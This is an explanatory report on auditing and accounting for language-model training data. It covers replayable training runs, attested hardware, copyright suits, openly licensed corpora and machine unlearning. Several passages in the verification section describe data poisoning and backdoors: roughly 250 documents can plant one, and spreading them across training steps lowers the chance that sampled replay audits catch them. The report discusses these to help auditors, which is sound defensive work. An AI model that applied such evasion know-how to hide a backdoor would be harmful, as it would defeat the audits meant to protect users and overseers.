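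Secretly added data is harder to catch. The memory check can't find it because the verifier doesn't have the extra documents. Retraining can, and did when the team added just 5% computer code to one stretch of training on web text. But the verifier has to retrain a stretch that contains the added data. If the developer added data throughout training, almost any stretch would work, and a large addition in one place would cause a jump in the weights. A modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected.

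Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, and as few as 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The method also doesn't work for training with rewards, where the model produces much of the data as it trains.

### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

Both methods need a tolerance because two honest training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

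- **Starting from the left:** 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.
- **Starting from the right:** 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Then 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real computers keep more digits, but they still round, and training involves an enormous number of long sums. A GPU splits each sum into parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip. The small rounding differences change the weights slightly, which changes the calculations in the next step, so two runs on different chips drift apart. Most training software has a "deterministic" mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine with the same setup. An auditor with different hardware would still get different weights, and a dishonest developer could blame any small mismatch on rounding.

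### A training run that anyone can replay

In September 2026 Gensyn, which sells related technology, released a model designed to remove that excuse. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model with 1.6 billion weights whose training anyone can repeat exactly, one step at a time.

Gensyn's software makes different chips add numbers in the same fixed order, round in the same way and generate the same random numbers. The corpus and a published seed determine a single sequence of training passages. The number of GPUs affects only which GPU loads each passage, so an auditor with one device can reconstruct exactly what the cluster of 48 GPUs processed.

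At every step, the cluster computed a hash of its data, weights, optimizer state and gradients. Gensyn published these hashes, the corpus and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. To replay a step, an auditor's computer does each GPU's share of the work in turn, adds the results in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and compares the hashes. If one bit differs, the hashes won't match. The software runs on ordinary processors, Apple computers and consumer GPUs.

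This precision slows training. On the same six machines, optimized PyTorch, the standard training software, processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second. Hashing took another six seconds per step, which widened the gap to nearly sevenfold. OPEN-1B therefore trained on only 400 billion tokens, which took 27.8 days. It averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for Olmo 2 1B, which had trained on ten times as much text. Gensyn also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to save time, which seems to have made the model somewhat worse at predicting text.

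### How much replaying is enough?

OPEN-1B's training took 80,957 steps. If auditors replay a random 1% of them, about 810, they have a 1% chance of catching a single altered step. If the developer altered 100 steps, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice, auditors can't check any step directly, because Gensyn published the full state of the model only every 100 steps. To check step 5,050, they would have to start from the checkpoint at step 5,000 and replay everything in between. It makes more sense to replay whole intervals between checkpoints, and 1% of the run is about eight intervals. The chance of catching an altered step would be about 65% if the 100 altered steps were in 100 different intervals, but only 1% if they were all in the same one.

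Someone planting a backdoor might not need 100 steps. For most of the run, each step used 1,152 passages of about 4,000 tokens, so 250 poisoned documents could fit into one step, though a single update might have little effect on the model. If the attacker spread the documents over 25 steps, replaying a random 1% of all steps would have a 22% chance of including at least one of those 25. Replaying a sample can deter widespread cheating, but ruling out a backdoor from undisclosed data requires replaying almost every step.

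Auditing a model this small is affordable. At the speed Gensyn measured, one H100 would take about 15 minutes per step, or 21,000 hours for the whole run. At $2 per hour, a 1% audit would cost about $400 and a complete one about $42,000. Gensyn plans for many volunteers to check individual steps. Someone would have to assign the steps at random. Otherwise, volunteers might choose the steps just after a checkpoint, which are quickest to reach, and a dishonest developer could tamper only with later ones.

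Larger models would be much more expensive. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 costs about $1.6 million at normal speed. If the slowdown were still fivefold, training it this way would cost about $8 million, and a complete replay would cost about the same again.

The audit also depends on Gensyn's own library of mathematical operations, RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call "proprietary". A mistake in the library could affect the original run and every replay in the same way, so the hashes would still match. The result would be more convincing if an independent team wrote its own software that followed the same rules and got the same hashes.

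### Other ways to check a training run

In **refereed delegation**, two or more parties independently do the same training. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), an earlier project from Gensyn, describes how a referee with little computing power can settle a disagreement between them. The referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find where they first differ. The parties repeat that stretch with more frequent checkpoints until they have narrowed the dispute to one step, and then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee then does that calculation to see who was wrong.

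The referee will reach the right result if at least one party is honest, but not if they all collude. The method's main drawback for accountability is that somebody has to pay for a second full training run. Its way of narrowing down a dispute could still be useful with a published run like OPEN-1B's, because a challenger who got a different hash could reduce the disagreement to one calculation that a court's expert could check.

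**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights it used. In principle, they would be ideal for closed models, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the calculation itself. One system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image model. At that rate, proving 80,957 steps would take more than two years.

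*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving something narrower. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the developer can't change the weights after seeing the text, it can't train the model for the test. An auditor could use this method to look for signs that a secret model had memorized a particular document, but the method doesn't prove which data the developer used.

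**Attested hardware** has a protected area that the computer's operator can't read or alter, and the chip signs a record of what ran there. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used this for training on Intel and NVIDIA chips. A big dataset won't fit in protected memory, and someone could change the files on disk, so the software hashes each document as it loads it. The chip then signs the hashes of the dataset, the settings and the finished model together. If the auditor has also checked the training program, the signed record is evidence that the developer used no other data or settings, and the data can stay secret.

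These are the largest language models that researchers have tested with each method:

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (OPEN-1B) | 1.6 billion weights, all of pretraining | About 5 times normal training, plus the replays |
| Refereed delegation (Verde) | 1 billion weights for training, 8 billion for fine-tuning | At least two runs, each 67% slower for the 1-billion-weight model on a high-end GPU |
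| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations on a short text |
| Attested hardware (PAL\*M) | 124 million weights for training, 8 billion for fine-tuning | Under 11% extra for common operations |

Attested hardware looks the most practical for large closed models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a paper from the company Confidential.ai, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that the protected mode slowed training by 10% to 13% for models with about 41 to 43 billion weights. With 8-bit numbers, the slowdown was 24%. But they used a single machine with eight GPUs, and the protected mode blocks the fast direct transfers between machines that large clusters rely on. The checks can also be slow. When Chantasantitam and colleagues hashed documents one at a time as the program read them from disk, two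 dataset-processing tasks took about 60% and 74% longer.

For older GPUs without a protected mode, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that a protected processor repeat a random sample of the GPU's work.

A bigger worry is that the developer often owns the machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that nobody physically tampers with the chips, and exclude attacks that extract secrets from signals such as timing. Those assumptions are more reasonable when an independent data centre holds the hardware than when the company under audit does. Asad and Grunseid measured speed but did not test whether the protection works.

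### What a perfect replay leaves unproved

If auditors replayed every step of OPEN-1B's training and every hash matched, they would know that this corpus produced these weights, but not where the corpus came from. Gensyn assembled it from four public collections, mostly of web pages, and relied largely on filtering that other teams had already done. Because the replay starts after that work, it can't show whether a page's author agreed to its use, whether a code file carries the right licence, or whether a passage that looks human-written came from another company's model.

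A poisoned document could also be in the published corpus. OPEN-1B's corpus has 332 million documents, so nobody will read them all. A replay would reproduce the poisoned document's effect on the model. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit lets someone be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That claim is too strong, because people can have all the data and still miss its effects, as with the numbers generated by the owl-loving model.

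OPEN-1B is also only a base model. A company that wants to prove how it made a chatbot would need to make every stage of post-training reproducible too, including training with rewards. Otherwise, outsiders might be able to verify the base model but not the chatbot built on it.

Finally, users need to know that the model answering them is the one the auditors checked. Anyone who downloads the weights can compare their hash with that of the audited weights. Customers of an online service can't, and the company could be running a later version or a cheaper, compressed one. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest linking signed records, one covering the model's training and another showing that the same weights produced a given answer. For a commercial chatbot, those records would also need to cover the system prompt and filters.

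## Who owns the training data, and who may publish it?

Nobody owns a web-scale corpus as a whole. Most of its documents belong to the people who wrote them or to their publishers, so a developer that releases its training data is publishing other people's work. The developer may have the right to train on a document but not to publish it.

### Training on a book and giving it away

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right, with some exceptions, to copy, distribute and adapt their work. Training involves copying, because the developer has to download a text before a model can learn from it. American developers defend this as fair use, an exception that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and on whether it harms the market for the original.

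In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the fair use defence, as White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* explains. Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's training on books "exceedingly transformative", meaning that the company used them for a very different purpose from the original. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, because the authors suing it had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

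This reasoning would not help a developer that published the books, since people could then read them without buying them. Even in these two cases, the companies won only on training. Contreras (2026), a law professor, notes that Alsup did not accept that it was fair use for Anthropic to build a general-purpose library from pirated books. Meta still faced a trial in July 2026 on other issues, including a claim that it passed pirated books to other people while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

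The law on training could still change. A federal appeals court has ruled against a legal research startup that copied material from Westlaw, a legal database. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Licences and contracts can settle who owns training data and who may publish it, and the two answers sometimes differ. The Creative Commons licence CC BY lets anyone copy, adapt and share a work if they credit its author, while other Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use or adaptation. A private contract can allow a developer to train on a publisher's archive but forbid it to share the files. Terms can also change. Reddit restricted the use of its posts for language models in 2023, so a corpus compiled earlier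 may contain posts that a developer could not freely download today.

A licence on a whole dataset can be misleading. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that several datasets, including Ai2's earlier corpus Dolma, carry the ODC-By licence, which covers the collection but not the documents in it. Ai2 can give up only its own rights in a collection of web pages, not the rights of the people who wrote them.

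### Text, links or a recipe

A developer that can't safely publish its text could publish links to it, or a recipe for collecting it again.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Search and count the actual documents | The developer distributes other people's work and may have to withdraw it |
| Links | Download whatever is still online | Pages move, change and disappear |
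| Recipe | Run the code to rebuild the corpus | It takes money, and the sources may be gone |

Publishing the text itself is the most useful option for audits but carries the most legal risk, as the removal of the Pile showed. Publishing links avoids distributing the works, but links stop working over time. More than a fifth of those in the image dataset CommonPool had failed within two years.

Even a developer that publishes only links has usually copied the works. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION because one of his photographs was in its dataset. LAION had published only a link and a caption, but it had downloaded the photograph to check that the two matched. In September 2024, a Hamburg court ruled that this copying fell under a German exception for scientific research. Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 but allowed a further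 appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The terms of the website hosting the photograph had prohibited automated downloading, but the higher court held that the ban was not machine-readable. The courts did not have to decide whether a company could train a commercial model on the photograph.

RedPajama, an open copy of the training mix for Meta's first Llama, shows how publishing instructions for rebuilding a dataset can fail. Its books section came from a script that downloaded Books3, a collection of pirated books, from Hugging Face. After Hugging Face removed Books3 in October 2023, the script could no longer rebuild that part of the corpus.

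The best compromise is probably to publish the text where its licence allows, and otherwise to publish a link and a hash, so that auditors can check any copies they find elsewhere against the hash.

### Do lawsuits punish disclosure?

Developers who keep their data secret often argue that publishing a list of sources invites lawsuits. The case against Apple is good evidence for this. In April 2024 Apple released OpenELM, a family of small research models, and described what it had trained them on. Hendrix and Roberson (2025), in *Class Action Complaint*, used that description to connect Apple to their novels:

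1. Apple's paper on OpenELM listed the "Books" section of RedPajama in a table of training data.
2. RedPajama's documentation identified that section as a copy of Books3.
3. The paper on the Pile explained that Books3 came from Bibliotik, a pirate library.
4. The two novelists' books were in Books3.

The novelists had a much weaker case against the models behind Apple Intelligence, Apple's commercial product. Apple had disclosed only that it used licensed data, web pages and "publicly available or open-sourced datasets", so the novelists could only infer that these datasets probably included Books3.

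In its answer of March 2026, Apple (2026) admitted training OpenELM on the RedPajama books and argued that this was fair use. It also admitted that the data for some of its commercial models contained books or parts of books, but did not name them. The court has combined the novelists' suit with two others (Keller Rohrback's *Apple Intelligence*), and in May 2026 it was still planning the timetable. The best-documented claim against Apple concerns OpenELM, a non-commercial model, because Apple documented that model more fully than its others.

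Authors have also sued Databricks and MosaicML, which Databricks bought in 2023. MosaicML had listed the same RedPajama books among the training data for its MPT models. In April 2026 a judge let the direct infringement claims proceed because the authors had adequately tied the copying of their books to the companies' training, according to *Judge*, a 2026 report by Mealey's. MosaicML has since admitted downloading Books3 and the RedPajama books. On 18 December, Judge Charles Breyer will hear both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). Two novelists brought a similar suit against Salesforce in October 2025 over models whose published data list also included the RedPajama books.

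But secrecy has not kept other companies out of court. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August. Midjourney and xAI, which tied for last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, are among the defendants. In November, two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits against the companies behind Grok (Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*).

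The most expensive case so far, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was mainly about books that Anthropic had downloaded without telling the public. The authors' lawyers learned how many there were only after suing, when the company had to hand over evidence. A judge gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. There were so many pirated works that damages could have reached $1 trillion, according to Soni's *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors*. The judge had excluded Books3, the collection that other developers had publicly named, from the class of works covered by the case.

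Secrecy may still deter some lawsuits, even though secretive companies have been sued. The most secretive companies are also among the richest, which makes them attractive to sue, and nobody can count the suits that secrecy prevented. Secrecy probably protects companies best against people with little money. Disney could sue Midjourney by showing that its model produced pictures of Disney characters, but an illustrator who can't find out whether a developer used her drawing may have no facts to support a complaint.

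Publishing a data list makes a developer easier to sue, but it doesn't make the copying any less legal. If every developer had to publish an equally detailed list, honest developers would no longer be at a disadvantage to the others, though all would still be liable for any infringement.

The Databricks case could change how risky it is to publish. The authors there argue that training on pirated copies should not count as fair use, however transformative the purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, opposed this in August 2026 in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). They call the authors' position a new "data provenance requirement" and argue that downloading an unauthorised copy for a transformative purpose is itself transformative. They add that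 Alsup expressed doubts about that argument in *Bartz* but did not base his decision on them.

If the authors win, developers with open corpora will be the easiest to catch, because anyone can check where their data came from. But a developer that used only lawful copies could then publish its sources as a defence, which would give companies a reason to be open that they now lack.

### Corpora that anyone may share

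A developer can avoid most of these problems by training only on text that anyone may copy and share. Kandpal and colleagues collected about eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources for the Common Pile. The collection includes government documents, old books, research papers, computer code and Wikipedia. They excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation.

Finding such text takes careful checking, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". To avoid it on YouTube, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own openly licensed videos, then transcribed over 1.1 million of them. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. A notice may apply to only one picture on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest websites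 by hand and kept only those where everything had an open licence.

They trained two models, called Comma, on this data, each with 7 billion weights. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training length on more than half of the benchmarks. It was particularly good at coding and academic knowledge. It was weaker on some tests of everyday common sense, possibly because the corpus contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

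The comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers now train on far more text. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most of the tests. The team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens for the second Comma model. Openly licensed text can produce a respectable small model, but there may not be enough of it to compete with the largest companies.

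Common Corpus is a similar collection of 7.4 terabytes in a wider range of languages. Kandpal and colleagues trained small, otherwise identical models on each corpus, and the Common Pile model scored higher on every benchmark. But Common Pile is their own corpus, and the tests were in English, which Common Corpus contains much less of. Their criticism of its licensing matters more for accountability. Common Corpus doesn't keep full licence information for every document, and some of its data comes from OpenAlex, a research catalogue whose licence records are sometimes wrong.

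An open licence is also weak evidence of consent to AI training. Someone who put a CC BY licence on an essay in 2012 agreed to let strangers reuse it, but probably didn't foresee that it would be used to train a chatbot. The licence requires credit too. A developer can easily keep the author's name next to her essay in a corpus, but nobody can reliably credit her when a model draws on the essay in an answer.

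### Opting out, even after the crawl

Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away by putting instructions in a robots.txt file, though this usually affects only later visits. Apple's crawler began collecting pages in about 2015, but publishers could not opt out of AI training until about June 2024. Hendrix and Roberson argue that the opt-out came too late because Apple had already trained its models on the pages.

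When a page's owner opts out, the Apertus team also removes copies of the page collected in earlier years. Xu and colleagues also exclude material whose licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, or requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. The public list of datasets records these decisions, so outsiders can challenge them.

The rule is harder to apply to images. One large collection keeps the address of the page where each image appeared, and excluding sites that had opted out removed about 2% of the collection. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were on record would have removed 96%. The team chose the first option, which treats sites with no record as if they had agreed. The team notes that it can't apply opt-outs by website to datasets that give only the address of the company hosting the image.

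Apertus also reduces memorization by training with Goldfish loss, which skips some of the tokens that the model would normally learn to predict. The model is therefore never trained to predict a complete passage and is less likely to reproduce it verbatim. This matters to authors because a model that can reproduce a book is another way of distributing it.

These measures are more respectful than most developers' practices, but they have limits. Only a website's operator controls its robots.txt file, so a novelist can't use it to keep crawlers from a copy of her book on somebody else's site. Version 1.5 also started from the weights of version 1.0. If a site opted out between the two, the team could leave its pages out of the new data, but the model had already been trained on them.

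### Training on data that never leaves its owner

Some owners would let a model learn from their data if they didn't have to hand it over. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a model for them at Ai2. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router chooses which groups of weights, called experts, process each token. In FlexOlmo, each expert comes from a different owner's data:

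1. Ai2 trains an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on public data and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner makes a second copy of the layers that will become its expert. It freezes all the original weights and trains only the new expert, alongside the frozen one, on its own data. Because every owner trains with the same frozen model, the experts later work together.
3. The owner also creates a router embedding, which represents the kind of text its expert handles. It starts as the average of the embeddings of sample documents, and training then adjusts it.
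4. The owner sends Ai2 the expert's weights and the router embedding, but none of the documents.
5. Ai2 puts the experts into one model and stacks their embeddings to form the router. No further training is necessary, though a little extra training of the router on public text improves the results.

When the finished model processes a token, the router compares a list of numbers representing that token with each expert's embedding. It picks the experts with the highest scores and blends their outputs:

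output = w₁ × (output of expert 1) + w₂ × (output of expert 2) + …

The shares w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, and a higher score gives an expert a larger share. Suppose a newspaper's expert scores 4, the public expert 3 and a maths expert 1, and the model uses the two with the highest scores. Softmax, the standard formula, gives the newspaper's expert 73% and the public expert 27%. If the newspaper withdraws, Ai2 deletes that expert and its embedding. The public expert then gets 88% and the maths expert 12%, and no retraining is needed.

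To test this, Shi and colleagues combined public data with sets of maths, code and educational text. They compared the result with ordinary mixture-of-experts models trained on all the data together:

| Model | Average score on 24 tests |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Trained together, same computing but half the data | 46.3 |
| Trained together, all the data and twice the computing | 51.5 |

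Keeping the data separate therefore reduced performance somewhat, but much less than leaving it out would have. A larger version with seven owners' experts averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, about 24% higher than the public model's 42.4, although the paper's abstract gives the gain as 41%. When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed on unrelated tasks.

An expert's weights can leak some of the text it learned from. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and let them try ten times to continue each one. The maths model on its own reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost exactly and FlexOlmo 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on them. These rates are low, but a hospital could not accept even 0.7% of its patient records leaking. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential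 privacy, a training method that mathematically limits what anyone can learn about a single record.

No real newspaper or hospital took part in the experiment. The "closed" data came from sources such as Common Crawl and open-access papers, and the team made sure the sets didn't overlap. But a newspaper's articles are often copied and quoted elsewhere, so the public expert might have been trained on some of them too. A newspaper could withdraw its expert only from copies of the model that Ai2 controls. Anyone who had already downloaded the full model could keep using that expert.

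FlexOlmo is better for data owners than for auditors. Outsiders can't read an owner's data, so they can't check it for abuse images, test questions or poisoned documents. But they can switch off the expert trained on that data and see whether a harmful behaviour disappears. That would show which owner to question, and it takes far less compute than retraining the model without that owner's data.

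### Who could give meaningful consent?

Consent means little unless people know what they are agreeing to, can refuse, and can bargain over the terms. Individual authors usually can't do any of these. Most developers don't tell them that their work is in the data, and refusing gives them almost no leverage. In the experiment with Olmo 2 1B, training on a single document barely improved the model's predictions, even for that document, so a developer would hardly notice if an author withdrew one document.

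FlexOlmo gives data owners real control, but it suits large owners best. Each owner in the experiment trained its expert on 50 billion tokens, about 400,000 novels' worth of text, although the maths owner reached that total by using its data three times. A big publisher or a group of hospitals might have enough text to do this, but a novelist would have to join with thousands of others.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposed a much larger collective body in 2023, a national public data trust that would collect text from the internet and feedback from paid annotators, then license them to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Its trustees would have a legal duty to act for the public and would report regularly to the legislature. The money could support people whose work the models depend on, such as artists, much as Canada's levy on blank media goes to musicians. The trust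 could also require developers to accept audits, so it could demand answers from them, which individual authors have no power to do.

A trust of this kind would have bargaining power, but it would collect people's work without asking each of them. An author who objected to all AI training could find that the trustees had licensed her books, and having trustees from many backgrounds would not solve this. It would be fairer to let individuals withdraw their own work and have the trust bargain over the rest. Few individual works matter much to a model, so the trust would lose little leverage unless very large numbers of people withdrew.

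The proposal postpones most questions about how to choose and control the trustees. It concedes that founding the trust would take a lot of political will, and that developers may come to need less human writing as models produce more of their own training data. US fair-use rulings have since added another difficulty. If a company can legally buy a book and train on it without the author's permission, it has no obvious reason to pay a trust for the same book. Congress would probably have to pass a law giving the trust some control over training data, and even then a company could train its models in another country.

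## Can data be removed from a model after training?

People can ask a developer to remove their data only if they know it is in the training data, and with a closed model they usually can't find out. If the developer publishes its corpus with a search tool, someone can search for their own name, find an old résumé and ask for its removal. Shen and colleagues call disclosure a necessary first step in protecting personal information, but point out that it achieves little unless privacy law lets people act on what they find.

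The developer could respond to her in three ways. It could delete the résumé from the dataset, which is quick but doesn't change models already trained on it. It could suppress some outputs so the model stops giving out her phone number, even if its weights still store it. Or it could try to remove the résumé's influence from the weights, which is called machine unlearning and is much harder.

### What European law requires

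The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten. An organisation must erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data or the person withdraws their consent. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists exceptions, including for free expression, legal claims and scientific research.

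The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, so a developer can't assume that its model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if anyone is very unlikely to obtain personal data about people in its training data, whether by extracting it from the weights or by asking the model questions. National regulators must judge this case by case.

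If a regulator finds that a developer trained on personal data unlawfully, it can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, as long as this is proportionate. The European Data Protection Board mentions unlearning only as one of several measures developers might adopt, and sets no technical standard for removing one person's data from a model.

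France's regulator, CNIL, holds that people can exercise their rights over models as well as datasets (*Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*). But it accepts that cost or technical difficulty may sometimes justify a refusal (*AI and GDPR*). Developers also don't have to keep identifying details just to answer requests (*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*). That is sensible, because keeping names would be bad for privacy, but it means developers will tell some people that they can't identify them.

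### Exact and approximate unlearning

A developer can remove a document from a model by deleting it from the dataset and training a new model from scratch. Repeating pretraining alone would cost more than $1.5 million for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, so retraining for every résumé that has to be removed is impractical.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, defined what a cheaper method would have to achieve. Since two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, there is no single correct model to aim for. They therefore compared distributions, meaning the range of models that a procedure might produce and the probability of each. Suppose that A is the training procedure, D is the full dataset, d is the data to remove and U is the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models:

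P(U(A(D), d) is in S) = P(A(D without d) is in S)

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. A common version, borrowed from differential privacy, requires that for every S:

P(U(A(D), d) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D without d) is in S) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, an outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. If ε and δ are both 0, the unlearning is exact.

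*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) describes a method with this kind of approximate guarantee. The developer saves a checkpoint partway through training and adds random noise to the finished weights. To remove data, the developer goes back to the checkpoint, trains from there on the remaining data and adds noise again. The noise hides whatever small trace the deleted data left in the checkpoint.

Most unlearning methods for language models have no such guarantee. Researchers adjust the weights and then test whether the model behaves as if it had forgotten.

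### SISA: retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues also proposed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated) training to reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer splits the dataset into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that a document can influence only one model. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time and saves a checkpoint before each addition. The system combines the models' outputs by vote to produce an answer.

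Suppose a developer has 1 million documents in 10 shards of 100,000, and each shard has five slices of 20,000. Each model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on, going through the documents once at each step. Training one model therefore takes:

20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 + 80,000 + 100,000 = 300,000 document readings

Training all ten models takes 3 million readings. Suppose somebody asks the developer to remove a document in slice 4 of shard 7. The other nine models never trained on it. The developer deletes the document, loads the checkpoint that shard 7's model had reached before slice 4, and repeats the last two steps. That takes 80,000 + 100,000 = 180,000 readings, or 6% of the number needed to retrain everything.

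The best case is a document in the last slice, which takes only 100,000 readings, a thirtieth of the full cost. This matches Bourtoule and colleagues' formula for the largest possible saving from S shards with R slices each:

S × (R + 1) ÷ 2 = 10 × 6 ÷ 2 = 30

The average over all five slices is 220,000 readings, about a fourteenth of the number needed for full retraining. But this advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If 30 requests arrive together, each shard has only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of being unaffected, so the developer would have to retrain nearly every model.

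In Bourtoule and colleagues' own tests, SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices handled 8 removal requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19 points, because each model had too few examples to learn a difficult task well. Starting from an already trained model cut the loss to about 2 points, but the developer would then need another way to remove data from that starting model.

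Language modeling is an even harder task, and a developer would have to run every shard's model to answer each question. SISA also can't help with models that already exist, because it has to be in place from the start of training. FlexOlmo applies a similar idea to a few large data owners by letting a developer delete the expert trained on one owner's data.

### Pushing the model away from the data

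Methods for existing models usually change the finished weights directly. A well-known one is gradient difference, or GradDiff. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write it as a search for the weights that minimise:

R − ρF

R is the model's loss on the data it should keep, F is its loss on the data it should forget, and ρ sets how hard to push. (R also includes a term that discourages large weights.) The method therefore makes the unwanted text less probable while trying to keep everything else the same. These invented figures, with ρ set at 0.5, show the danger:

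| | R (keep) | F (forget) | R − ρF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| After a little | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| After too much | 4.0 | 9.0 | −0.5 |

If a model that had never trained on the unwanted text would have a forget loss of 2.5, the developer should stop at the second row. But the third row scores better on the formula, even though the model is much worse at everything by then. F has no upper limit, so further damage to the model can always improve the score.

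Newer methods try to avoid this. NPO shrinks the training update from each example as the model forgets it, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted material.

In a test on handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues adjusted several unlearning methods until the models' loss on the data to be forgotten matched that of a model retrained without it. The resulting models still gave different outputs from the retrained one and from each other. So a developer that reports only this loss hasn't shown that its model behaves as if it had never trained on the data.

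### Using old checkpoints to remove data

Publishing checkpoints can make removal cheaper. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, developed a method called Model State Arithmetic (MSA), which uses a checkpoint from before the model trained on the unwanted documents:

1. Train the old checkpoint on only those documents.
2. Subtract the checkpoint's original weights from its new ones. The result, called the forget vector, estimates how the documents change a model.
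3. Subtract a multiple of the forget vector from the finished model's weights.

In symbols, this is:

new weights = final weights − α × (θ₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the checkpoint, θ₁ is the checkpoint after training on the documents, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a model has two weights, which are (1.0, 2.0) at the checkpoint and (1.3, 1.9) after training on the documents. The forget vector is then (0.3, −0.1). If the final weights are (2.0, 2.5) and α is 1, the corrected weights are (1.7, 2.6). Rezaei and colleagues can also add a similar vector for a sample of data the model should keep, to limit the damage.

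The compute needed to remove data depends on the size of the unwanted data, not of the whole corpus. Four novels come to about half a million tokens, which one GPU could process in roughly four minutes at the speed Ai2 reached when training its 32-billion-weight model. Removal would actually need several GPUs and several passes, but it would still take almost no compute compared with retraining.

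Anyone can use MSA on a downloaded copy of a model such as Olmo or Pythia, because the checkpoints are public. They also need to know when the model trained on the documents they want to remove, which they can work out if the developer has published the order of the training data.

### How well do these methods work?

Rezaei and colleagues compared MSA with other methods on the 7-billion-weight Olmo 2, using three benchmarks:

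- **TOFU** trains a model on facts about 200 fictional authors, then asks it to forget some of them, in this case 10%.
- **MUSE-Books** trains it on 29 books and asks it to forget four.
- **RESTOR** trains it on false statements about well-known people and things, then tests whether unlearning restores what it knew before.

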